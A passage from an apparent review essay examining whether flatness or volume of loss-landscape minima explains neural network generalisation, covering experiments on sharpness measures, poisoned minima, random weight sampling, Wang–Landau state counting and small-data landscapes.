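A defender of the flat minima hypothesis could reply that many of these networks were not at minima. Practitioners rarely train on ImageNet until the training error reaches zero, and away from a minimum the loss can rise because the landscape slopes rather than because it curves. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked this by training 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR10 and keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks that shared the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures), flatter ones did clearly better. Across all the convolutional networks,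 however, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. For the transformers it was −0.68 on raw scores. None of the twelve definitions of sharpness they tried gave either of the two results they were looking for.

### Why no single measure works

A simple model helps to explain these failures. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a coefficient $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are weights, and adds up the results. Under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, Andriushchenko and colleagues worked out two forms of sharpness that rescaling does not affect. One is the average rise in loss around a minimum, which depends on $\sum_i|\beta_i|$, and the other is the worst rise, which depends on $\max_i|\beta_i|$.

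Suppose one solution has coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$ and another has $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. The first is flatter by the average measure, which is the sum of the coefficients here (1 against 2), but the second is flatter by the worst-case measure, which is their maximum (0.5 against 1). A small sum is the better sign of generalisation if only a few inputs matter in the true rule, whereas a small maximum is better if they all matter about equally. The right measure therefore depends on how many inputs matter, which cannot be determined from the shape of the loss landscape.

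They then trained 200 such models on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of which were irrelevant. The measure suited to the problem correlated with test loss at about 0.8. The two measures could rank the models in opposite orders. Nobody knows the corresponding fact about ImageNet, so a researcher working with it cannot choose the right measure in advance.

### Sharper networks that generalise better

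The vision transformers trained on ImageNet and the CLIP classifiers differed in several settings at once. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) changed one thing at a time. They trained ten networks without regularisation (measures against overfitting), then added a regulariser and retrained each network from the same starting weights with the same order of examples. The regularisers were weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, data augmentation, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters.

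The table gives their averages for a convolutional network on CIFAR10. The training accuracies follow from the reported test accuracies and generalisation gaps. A higher value of relative flatness means a sharper minimum.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 100% | 72.0% | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 59.8 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75.1 |
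| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

Test accuracy rose with sharpness, the opposite of what the flat minima hypothesis predicts. The pattern was similar on CIFAR100, a version of the task with a hundred classes. It was less regular on TinyImageNet, where SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and made the minima slightly flatter.

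The two rows with augmentation are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. These networks did not quite fit the training set, so they are not strictly at minima of its loss landscape. They also learned from randomly cropped and rotated versions of the pictures, so their training data was more varied than the data on which Mason-Williams and colleagues measured sharpness. This additional data may explain part of their extra sharpness and part of their accuracy.

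Networks trained with SAM alone give a cleaner comparison, since they all fit the same training images perfectly. When Mason-Williams and colleagues increased the distance over which SAM searches for the worst loss from 0.0025 to 0.05, test accuracy rose from 73.3% to 79.4%, and relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima, rose from 22.3 to 75.1. But the networks trained with the smallest distance were both flatter and more accurate than the unregularised ones. Sharpness is therefore no more reliable a sign of good generalisation than flatness.

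The networks' confidence in their predictions may account for some of the difference. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, warn that with the usual classification loss, large weights can make a minimum look deceptively flat. They cite earlier work by Granziol showing that networks with a penalty on large weights can be sharper and still generalise better. The unregularised networks may look flat in their last layer only because they are very confident about their training set, in which case the table partly reflects a fault in the measure. This cannot fully explain the weak correlations elsewhere, because Andriushchenko and colleagues also found them after standardising the output scores.

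Mason-Williams and colleagues instead think that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned, and that some problems need a complex one. To test this, they took a problem like Huang and colleagues' two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. At every distance, all 100 of their networks classified every training and test point correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. Each gap gives a different dataset, so this does not contradict the claim that the flatter of two minima in one landscape is better. But it means that a high sharpness value alone is not evidence of memorisation.

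They also made CIFAR10 more complex, meaning harder to fit, by replacing a growing share of the training labels with random ones, which have no pattern to learn. As that share rose from zero to 100%, relative flatness went from 33.7 to 47.1, and another measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, went from 0.03 to 283. The increase in the Fisher–Rao norm is less impressive than it looks, because Mason-Williams and colleagues measured sharpness with the original labels. A network that has fitted random labels has a high loss on the original ones, so it is not at a minimum of the loss landscape being measured.

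Relative flatness in the last layer depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the labels, so it doesn't have this problem. But anyone choosing by relative flatness would pick a network trained on purely random labels, which can't have learned to recognise anything, over the networks trained with augmentation, which classified 88.6% of test pictures correctly. The network trained on random labels scored 47.1 and the networks trained with augmentation scored 2,903, where a lower score means a flatter minimum.

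### The assumption behind the usual picture

Explanations of the flat minima hypothesis often include a drawing of a training loss curve with one wide valley and one narrow one. A second curve, for the test loss, has the same shape but is shifted slightly to one side. At the bottom of the training curve's wide valley, the test loss is only slightly higher than the training loss, but at the bottom of the narrow one it is much higher.

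If the test loss is a copy of the training loss shifted by a distance $s$, then at a training minimum with curvature $\lambda$ the test loss is about $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$. For the same shift, a minimum with a hundred times the curvature therefore has about a hundred times the test loss.

Chen and colleagues point out that there is no principled reason to expect a shift. The two losses are averages over different examples, so all one can say in general is that

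$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta)=L_{\text{train}}(\theta)+g(\theta),$$

where $g$ is whatever difference the other examples make. At a minimum where the training loss is zero, the test loss equals $g(\theta)$, and the curvature of the training loss does not appear in it. If $g$ is 0.3 at the flat minimum and 0.1 at the sharp one, the sharp one generalises better. A shift is the special case in which $g$ happens to be large wherever the training loss is steep.

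Flatness does limit something, but it is not $g$. Chen and colleagues, building on work by Ma and Ying, consider a network trained with squared error that fits its data exactly. The trace of the Hessian is then the average, over the training examples, of the squared sensitivity of the output to the parameters. The first layer's weights $W$ multiply the input $x$, so sensitivity to those weights and sensitivity to the input are linked:

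$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

If the minimum is flat and the first layer's weights are not too large, the output can change only slowly as the input moves away from a training example. This is another form of the wide-margin argument and has the same limit, because a network can be stable near all its training examples and still be wrong elsewhere.

### A flat minimum that fails

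Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, constructed problems in which this happens. Their problems are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss's graph never passes below the graph. Such losses have no separate valleys, and ordinary gradient descent is known to generalise well on the smooth convex losses they study. Their proofs also use a very strict definition of flatness, in which a minimum is $\rho$-flat if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance $\rho$ of it.

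One of their constructions goes as follows for a training set of ten examples.

1. The model has 1,025 parameters, whose total length can be at most 1. Each example $z$ is a list of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. If $z_i=1$, parameter $w_i$ counts towards the loss on that example, and if $z_i=0$ it does not. The last parameter always counts.

2. The loss on an example depends on the length of the part of $w$ that counts. It is zero up to length $\rho$ and grows quadratically after that:
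$$f(w,z)=\tfrac12\max\Bigl\{\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{1024} z_iw_i^2+w_{1025}^2}-\rho,\;0\Bigr\}^2.$$
Let $\rho$ be 0.1. Setting every parameter to zero is then a perfect solution for all possible examples, with a flat region of radius 0.1 around it.

3. The chance that a given parameter counts in none of the ten training examples is 1 in 1,024. Since there are 1,024 such parameters, the chance that at least one of them never counts is about 63%. Call it $w_I$.

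4. Set $w_I$ to 1 and all the other parameters to zero. The training loss is zero, because $w_I$ never counts. If the parameters now move by up to 0.1 in any direction, the part that counts still has a length of at most 0.1, so the training loss stays at zero. For larger movements, the worst loss is as low as it can be around any setting. No minimum of this training loss is flatter.

5. On a new example, $w_I$ counts with probability one half, and the loss is then $\tfrac12(1-0.1)^2=0.405$. The expected loss on new data is about 0.2, however flat the minimum is.

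6. Now set the last parameter to 0.1 and all the others to zero. The part that counts has a length of exactly 0.1 on every possible example, so the loss is zero on the training set and on all new data. But if the last parameter grows by any amount $\delta$, the loss rises at once by $\tfrac12\delta^2$. This minimum is sharp, and it generalises perfectly.

The shifted picture fails here because the missing examples add a loss term that depends on $w_I$, rather than moving the training loss sideways. The minimum in step 4 was flat because $w_I$ had no effect on the training loss. Such a parameter is less likely to exist with more data. With 20 examples instead of ten, the chance that any of the 1,024 parameters has no effect on the training loss is only about 0.1%.

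The construction is limited evidence against the flat minima hypothesis. Setting every parameter to zero gives a minimum that is as flat as the one that generalises badly, yet it generalises perfectly. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a problem exists in which every flat minimum fails. The sharp minimum lies on the edge of the flat region around zero, so it is sharp only in that the loss rises in the worst direction. All three minima belong to one connected region of zero training loss. The number of parameters must also grow exponentially with the number of examples, reaching about $10^{30}$ for a training set of 100.

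Schliserman and colleagues proved that a method designed to look for flat minima can still find one that generalises poorly. They studied a version of gradient descent that lowers the worst loss within a radius $r$ of the current parameters, and built a problem in which many nearby points tie for the worst. If the method always breaks these ties unfavourably, each step moves a new parameter slightly in a direction that affects the loss on new examples but not the training loss. After enough steps these movements add up, and with $r$ slightly larger than $\rho$, the method ends at a flat minimum with a high expected loss on new data. This is a worst case with hand-picked settings, and it does not imply that such methods usually do harm.

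### Where flatness is still a useful sign

Flatness predicts generalisation best when the networks share a training procedure as well as a dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two among convolutional networks trained with the same augmentation, but it disappeared when they pooled the groups. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared 240 minima for each of two network designs on CIFAR10, using several batch sizes and learning rates. Flatter minima had smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Across the groups, sharper networks were generally better. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within a group disappears or reverses when several groups are combined.

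This would explain why careful experiments have reached opposite conclusions. A study that varies only the noise in SGD stays close to a single group and finds that flatter minima generalise better. Mixing augmentation, weight decay and pretrained models means comparing groups, and flatness then mostly reflects the procedure used to train each network. When one procedure leads to two minima of the same loss landscape, the flatter one often generalises better, though Fan and colleagues' random restarts show how noisy this relationship can be. Flatness alone gives no good reason to prefer one minimum over another if different procedures produced them.

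## Does training find the solutions with the most volume?

The volume hypothesis has two versions. In the first, training tends to end in large basins, the low-loss regions around single minima. In the second, among all interpolating solutions, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. The second version is not about training, so to explain why trained networks generalise well, it must be combined with the assumption that training picks a solution roughly as a random draw would.

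Scherlis and Belrose describe how close to a random draw training might be. In the strongest form of the idea, the probability density of ending at parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)},$$

where $\rho$ is the density from which the starting weights come and $L$ is the training loss. Two settings with the same $\rho$ and the same loss would then be equally likely. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent doesn't treat the inside of a basin evenly. It narrows the spread of the parameters exponentially faster along steep directions than along flat ones. They prefer a weaker form that applies only between basins, in which the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to the chance that random starting weights would land in it.

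These probabilities are far too small to check directly in a large network, so researchers have tested two consequences instead. Minima that training avoids should have less volume than the ones it finds, and networks found by drawing weights at random should generalise about as well as trained ones.

### Poisoned minima

Poisoned minima suit the first test, because they fit the training set but ordinary training doesn't reach them. Huang and colleagues produced theirs by minimising

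$$\frac{1-\beta}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log p_\theta(x,y)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{(x,y)\in P}-\log\bigl[1-p_\theta(x,y)\bigr].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the training set $D$. The second is low when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label of each picture in an extra set $P$. A large network can bring both terms close to zero. Raising $\beta$, the share of each batch that comes from $P$, makes the network generalise worse.

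On the swiss roll, Huang and colleagues saved the parameters at regular intervals during ordinary training and started poisoned training from each saved point. They found bad minima near every one. These minima fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was below 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary training passed near all of them and still ended at 98.5% test accuracy. Distance from the starting weights therefore can't explain why training avoids bad minima.

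On the photographs of house numbers, the basins around good minima had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad minima.

Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR10, adding wrongly labelled examples to each. The poisoned minima were usually much smaller, and the difference was noticeable even when the added examples amounted to about 3% of the original set. On CIFAR10, adding only a few wrongly labelled examples did not always shrink the minimum, which Fan and colleagues attributed to the network's low test accuracy on that dataset and to numerical error in the volume estimates.

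With their improved estimator, Scherlis and Belrose found the same difference in their image network with 3.4 million parameters. They used held-out test images, so they could detect the poisoned network's smaller volume without the poisoned examples. The poisoned network's volume was larger for much of training and fell below the ordinary network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation images and the poison images also diverged sharply. They suggest that the poison at first only slowed learning, and that the volume shrank once the network began to overfit.

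All three experiments agree with the basin version of the hypothesis, but they are not a very demanding test of it. A poisoned network has to fit more examples than an ordinary one, and each extra example restricts its parameters further. Extra examples with correct labels can also lead to smaller minima, so the wrong labels may not fully explain the small volume.

The experiments also compare one basin with another, but the chance of ending at a bad minimum depends on how many bad minima there are. With ten classes, there are more than $10^{10{,}000}$ ways to give wrong labels to 10,500 pictures. If each wrong labelling had its own minimum, with a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude smaller than that of the good one, the bad minima together would still have more volume. Nobody has shown that so many exist, but measuring a handful of basins can't rule it out.

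Even if training favours large basins, volume need not be the cause. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer "Flatter" Solutions*, a news item, describes research that attributes this preference to instabilities in training. A simple calculation shows how that could work. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=50$ the factor is $-4$, so the parameters jump to the other side and land four times as far away. Gradient descent can't settle in such a minimum, even if the basin is wide enough in other directions to have a large volume, whereas a method that picked basins purely by volume could.

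### Drawing weights at random

Random sampling avoids the problem of counting basins because it draws from all of them at once. The procedure, called "guess and check", draws all of a network's weights at random and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. The average test accuracy of the networks kept estimates how well interpolating solutions generalise when weighted by volume, or more exactly by their probability under the chosen distribution.

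The method requires so much computation that it is limited to tiny training sets. A random function that assigns one of two labels to each picture fits 16 examples with a probability of 1 in 65,536, and 32 examples with a probability of about 1 in 4 billion. The experiments therefore use pairs of classes, such as the digits 0 and 7.

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) compared networks from guess and check with networks trained by SGD. It concluded that the two generalise similarly at the same loss, and that generalisation therefore comes mostly from the architecture (the arrangement of units and layers) and little from SGD. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion.

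Later researchers disagree about what Peleg and Hein found. Fan and colleagues cite Peleg and Hein's study and the earlier one by Chiang and colleagues as confirming that random sampling and gradient descent give similar results, while Pakman and colleagues report that the randomly sampled networks generalised worse in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Pakman and colleagues are right, because although Peleg and Hein reproduced the similarity, they traced it to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD.

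Chiang and colleagues drew each starting weight evenly from the range $-1$ to $1$, which is large for such networks. Large weights produce large output scores, so the loss is already close to zero by the time the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes and SGD practically stops, often with the decision boundary still close to the training points. With these starting weights and 16 training images, Peleg and Hein's SGD networks had an average test accuracy of 83.6% and the random ones 82.8%. With a standard method that scales the starting weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%. The same change made no real difference to the random networks, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change how these networks classify any input.

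Another of their experiments shows that the trained networks are not typical interpolating solutions. They took 500 networks that guess and check had found, all with perfect training accuracy, and trained them further with SGD. Average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. If SGD moved among interpolating solutions only according to their volume, we would not expect it to improve networks that were already drawn at random.

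Still, 82.8% is far above the 50% that guessing would give. The architecture alone accounts for most of the improvement over chance in this task, which supports part of what Chiang and colleagues claimed. But the effect of SGD is hardly secondary, since it reduced the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%.

The comparison may be unfair to the hypothesis, because guess and check accepts any network with no training errors, including those whose boundaries pass very close to the training points, whereas SGD keeps lowering the loss. Random networks with an equally low loss might do as well as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues therefore compared networks at the same loss. They first adjusted for the size of the weights, because otherwise scaling up the weights of any network with no training errors would bring its loss close to zero.

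Peleg and Hein give two replies. First, networks properly trained with SGD reach losses so much lower than those of the random networks that almost none can be compared at equal loss. Second, when they started SGD from a good initialisation and stopped it after one pass through the data, the losses were comparable to those of the random networks, and the SGD networks were still more accurate at the same loss.

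The effect of width also depends on how the loss is adjusted for weight size. Chiang and colleagues divide the output scores by the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, while Peleg and Hein divide them by an estimate of how fast the output can change as the input changes. At a fixed level of adjusted loss, wider random networks generalise better with the first adjustment and worse with the second. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no adjustment. By that measure, widening the network improved the results of SGD and barely changed those of the random networks. Adding layers made the random networks' results worse, while those of SGD either got worse or stayed about the same.

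Their main experiments used at most 32 training examples. They also checked one pair of digits with 128 examples and found the same pattern. That is still very little data. For larger training sets, researchers need a way to estimate volumes without waiting for a random draw to fit the training data.

### Counting solutions with the Wang–Landau algorithm

In physics, the density of states counts how many arrangements of a material's particles have a given energy. For a neural network, the corresponding quantity is the number of parameter settings, or the volume of parameter space, with a given training loss or accuracy. Its logarithm is the entropy, so a "high-entropy" group of networks fills a large volume.

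Even tiny networks have too many possible weight settings to count one at a time. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single-layer network with 100 weights, each either $-1$ or $1$. It has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible settings, and visiting one every nanosecond would take more than $10^{13}$ years. A random walk through the settings doesn't solve this by itself, because it spends nearly all its time among the most common kinds of network and almost never reaches one that fits the data.

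The Wang–Landau algorithm pushes the walk away from the common kinds. Mele and colleagues used it to count settings by training error alone. Pakman and colleagues count them by training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$ together, and write $g(A,Q)$ for the number of settings with a given pair of values. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every pair of accuracies.
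2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the new network's accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\bigl(1,\;g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\bigr)$. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor $f$, which starts at $e\approx2.718$, and record one visit to that pair.
5. When all pairs have had a similar number of visits (typically when the least visited has at least 80% of the average), replace $f$ by $\sqrt f$, clear the record of visits and carry on. Stop when $\ln f$ has fallen to $2^{-17}$, which takes 17 such reductions.

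With correct estimates, the walk would visit every pair equally often. A pair with a million settings would have a million times as many places to land as a pair with one, but the rule in step 3 would make each of those settings a millionth as likely. If an estimate is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The corrections get smaller as the estimates improve because the factor $f$ shrinks. The result gives only ratios between the counts, but these are enough to show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit every training example.

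### Typical solutions that beat trained ones

The first such comparison supported the volume hypothesis more strongly than the hypothesis required. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Ge Zhang (2022) applied the algorithm to fully connected networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. The training set was 40 points on a two-armed spiral. For each level of training loss, Zhang calculated the volume-weighted average test accuracy over all parameter settings with that loss, and compared it with the test accuracy of networks trained to the same loss with the Adam optimiser.

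The typical settings had higher test accuracy than the trained networks in all eight comparisons, by at least nine percentage points. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 87%, while that of the trained networks ranged from 71% to 78%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this work to several other tasks and to networks with up to a million parameters in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). In the version published in April 2026, they conclude that high-entropy networks generally outperform those found by conventional training such as SGD. They call this the high-entropy advantage and found it was greater in narrower networks. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many of the models the test performance with the largest volume at low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network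 was wide enough.

These results support the second version of the volume hypothesis, that most of the volume generalises well. But they count against the idea that training behaves like a random draw, because if typical solutions are better than trained ones, training isn't ending at typical solutions. Zhang draws this conclusion too, describing the trained network as out of equilibrium, which in physics means the system has not yet settled into its typical states. Peleg and Hein found a difference in the opposite direction, which also means that training isn't a random draw.

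Trained networks can differ from typical (high-entropy) ones even when both generalise well. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares the two on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%. This suggests that two networks with the same test accuracy may come from quite different parts of parameter space.

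### Whether the advantage of gradient descent fades with data

Peleg and Hein found that trained networks outperformed random ones, while Yang and colleagues often found the reverse. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the first experiments used very few examples and the second used many. They proposed that the volume hypothesis holds for large datasets and fails for small ones, and used the Wang–Landau algorithm to examine the dataset sizes in between.

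They trained convolutional networks whose weights can only be $-1$ or $1$, on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Their base model has 75,958 parameters. They also tried a deeper model and one about twice the size. To keep the counting manageable, they included only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-point range around the most common value. The longest run still took 645 hours.

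Among networks with no training errors, the number of parameter settings drops very quickly on either side of the most common test accuracy. A random draw would therefore almost certainly have an accuracy close to this value, so Pakman and colleagues use it as the accuracy of random sampling. The table compares it with the accuracy of gradient descent for the base model. The last column gives the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

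| Training set | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 images | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.73 |
| MNIST, 300 images | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 1.99 |
| MNIST, 600 images | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 images | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 images | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 images | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.39 |

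As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the gap in percentage points between gradient descent and random sampling shrank for every model on both datasets. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally diminishes with more training data. But the gap would have to shrink eventually anyway, because it can't be larger than the error rate of random sampling. If random sampling had an error rate of 2%, gradient descent could be at most two points better, even if it never made a mistake.

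The ratio of error rates doesn't have this ceiling, and its trend differed between the two datasets. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. The ratio also rose on MNIST for the deeper model and the wider one, though gradient descent's results for the deeper one varied too much between runs for the rise to mean much. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell for all three models.

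Pakman and colleagues trained the networks both with gradient descent on the whole training set and with SGD on small batches. For the base model on MNIST, the ratio was 1.6 with full gradient descent and 1.4 with SGD, because SGD was less accurate (81.7% against 88.5% with 600 images). Full gradient descent was at least as accurate as SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and training set size. The noise from small batches therefore doesn't explain the advantage of gradient training in these networks.

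Which measure is better depends on the question. Accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing is the better measure of how far volume could account for a trained network's success. For the base model on MNIST, random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing with 30 images and 83% with 600, which supports Pakman and colleagues. But errors are the better measure of whether the choice of training method still matters with more data, and on MNIST gradient descent avoided a larger share of random sampling's errors with 600 images than with 30.

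The earlier studies may differ because of how they counted networks. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, counted every network without training errors, and trained networks did better than typical ones. Zhang, like Yang and colleagues, counted networks by their training loss, and typical networks often did better. A low loss is a stricter condition than the absence of errors because the network must also be confident. The amount of data fits the results less well, since Zhang used only 40 training points, hardly more than Peleg and Hein, and typical networks still did better.

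Zhang also counted only settings in which every weight lay within a fixed range. A network that must reach a low loss without large weights probably needs a wide margin, whereas Adam can also lower the loss by making the weights larger. So the comparison may partly show the benefit of small weights. Peleg and Hein's results count against this explanation, because they found SGD better at matched loss too, at least when they stopped it early. Separately varying the amount of data and the condition for counting a network would settle the matter, but none of these studies did so.

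The studies also disagree about the effect of network size. If flat solutions take up a greater share of larger networks, as Wilson suggests, random solutions should improve with width. Pakman and colleagues found that they improved by about two points on MNIST, Peleg and Hein found little change, and Zhang found that they got worse. Pakman and colleagues think these differences depend on the particular networks and datasets.

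Their own results come from networks with two-valued weights and at most 600 training images. They acknowledge that ordinary networks have continuous weights, and they do not claim to model large-scale training. A curve from 30 to 600 examples can't show whether random sampling would catch up with gradient descent at 60,000.

### Volume and simplicity

Solutions that generalise well fill so much of the weight space partly because a large network can compute a simple rule in many ways. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof based on this idea for networks whose weights come from a fixed list of values.

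Suppose a small network with $w$ units in each layer can compute the true rule, and the network in use has $D$ layers of $W$ units. Each weight can take $q$ values. We can place the small network inside the large one by fixing the weights that lead into $w$ units of each layer, roughly $wWD$ weights in total. The weights into all the other units can be anything, because the fixed weights from those units into the small network are zero. The settings that compute the true rule therefore make up at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of the total.

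Now consider a setting that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of new examples. It fits $n$ random training examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$. On average, then, the settings that are at least this bad and still fit the training set make up no more than $e^{-\epsilon n}$ of the total. The good settings outnumber them once

$$\epsilon n > wWD\ln q .$$

For a network with ten layers of 1,000 units, weights of $-1$ or $1$, and a true rule that needs ten units per layer, the right-hand side is about 69,000. With 1.4 million examples, a random interpolating solution would usually have an error rate of at most about 5%, even though the network has about 10 million weights. With fewer than 69,000 examples, the argument gives no limit on the error rate. Random solutions might still generalise well in that case, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

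*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the result to continuous weights within a bounded range. The original argument fails for these weights because fixing one exactly leaves a region with no volume. Each weight has to be free to move a little while the network still computes nearly the same function. Small changes can build up from layer to layer in deep networks, so the paper's general bound on the error is larger by a factor of up to about the depth of the small network.

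They also allow for wrong labels in the training set. With $m$ wrong labels, the error is at most $W(wD+m)d/n$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the depth of the small network. The contribution of wrong labels to this bound shrinks as the dataset grows if their number is fixed, but not if their share is fixed. Madhow and Wang note that nobody could carry out such a random draw in practice. They study it to find out how much generalisation is possible without help from the optimiser.

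In these proofs the true rule fills a large volume because a small network can compute it. This is relevant to the view of Pakman and colleagues, who doubt that volume is a basic explanation and see large volume as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions. They cite evidence from several groups that the probability of random weights producing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. They also cite Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks generalised worse when changed in ways that weakened this bias. A bias towards simple functions can also be defined without knowing which solutions will do well on new data.

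The objection seems right about the order of explanation, but it doesn't make volume irrelevant. Saying that random weights usually produce simple functions amounts to saying that simple functions fill more of parameter space. A function's volume includes every weight setting that computes it, not only those around one minimum. A function could therefore have a large total volume even if each of its minima were small and sharp, which is another reason that measuring individual basins gives only weak evidence about the second version of the hypothesis.

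A preference for simple functions also helps only if the true rule is simple for the network being used. Sterkenburg and colleagues made the same point about short descriptions in general. This preference doesn't fully explain the success of training either. The networks that Peleg and Hein drew at random already had whatever bias towards simplicity their architecture provides, but SGD still raised test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%.

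## Models trained on more data look sharp on a small dataset

The networks trained on 60 and on 60,000 MNIST images are both minima of the loss landscape computed from the 60 images. Fan and colleagues measured which of the two minima is flatter and larger. They did so in a small-data landscape, meaning a loss landscape computed from a small subset of the available training data:

1. Choose 60 MNIST images at random.
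2. Train one network on those 60 images, and train others of the same design on larger sets that contain them, up to the full 60,000.
3. Compute every network's loss on the 60 images only. It is close to zero for all of them, so each network is at a minimum of this landscape.
4. Estimate the volume of each minimum in this landscape from random directions, and measure each network's test accuracy.
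5. Repeat with ten choices of starting weights and training images, and average the results.

The network trained on 60 images had the largest volume and the lowest test accuracy. The network trained on 60,000 images had a far smaller volume but made only about a fourteenth as many errors.

Fan and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of the loss landscape through three networks, trained on 600, 6,000 and 60,000 images respectively. When they computed the loss from the 600 images, all three networks lay in low-loss regions. With all 60,000 images, only the network trained on the full set lay in a low-loss region. Training on the 600 images could in principle have ended at any of the three minima, but it never ended at either of the better two.

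The difference in flatness doesn't depend on how the estimator turns distances into volumes. In the 60-image landscape, every random step from the 60-image network went further before the loss crossed the threshold than any step from the 60,000-image network. The mean, median and smallest distances therefore rank the two networks in the same order as the largest. Fan and colleagues say that a measure using special directions, such as the one in which the optimiser moves, might be an exception.

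The flat minima hypothesis fails here because the sharper of two minima in the same landscape generalises much better. Training on 60 images ended at the larger minimum, which supports the volume hypothesis, but doubts about the measured volumes and the number of minima of each kind weaken that support.

Nobody would reach the sharp minimum by training on 60 images, so a defender of the flat minima hypothesis could argue that it is irrelevant in practice. But that defence leaves the hypothesis with much less to explain. Flatness might still explain why training on 60 images gives 67.5% accuracy and not something worse, but it can't explain the 30 points that the other 59,940 images add.

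### Other image datasets

The pattern was the same on CIFAR10, where the small-data landscape came from 50 images. A fully connected network trained on only those images was flatter but less accurate than one trained on the whole set, with a test accuracy of 19.7% against 52.8%. Fan and colleagues found the same trends with convolutional networks, though the differences in volume seemed smaller. They also found them on Fashion-MNIST and on the photographs of house numbers. With 60,000 house-number images, however, only two networks reached a low enough training loss in the time allowed, so the volumes at that size varied widely.

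They then computed landscapes from larger and larger subsets. A network trained on less data usually isn't a minimum in the landscape of a larger subset, because it misclassifies some of the added images. Among the networks that did fit a subset, the one trained on that subset always had the largest minimum. In the 600-image landscape, for example, the minimum found by training on 600 images had a larger volume than those found by training on 6,000 or 60,000.

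Flatness was still a useful sign of accuracy among networks trained on equally large datasets. Fan and colleagues took the networks they had trained on 11,000 MNIST images from different starting weights and measured their volumes in the landscapes of smaller subsets. The more accurate networks consistently had larger volumes. So in a small-data landscape, flatness can rank networks correctly if they were trained on the same amount of data, but wrongly if the amounts differed. The same kind of reversal appeared when researchers pooled networks from different training procedures.

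### A power law for the radius

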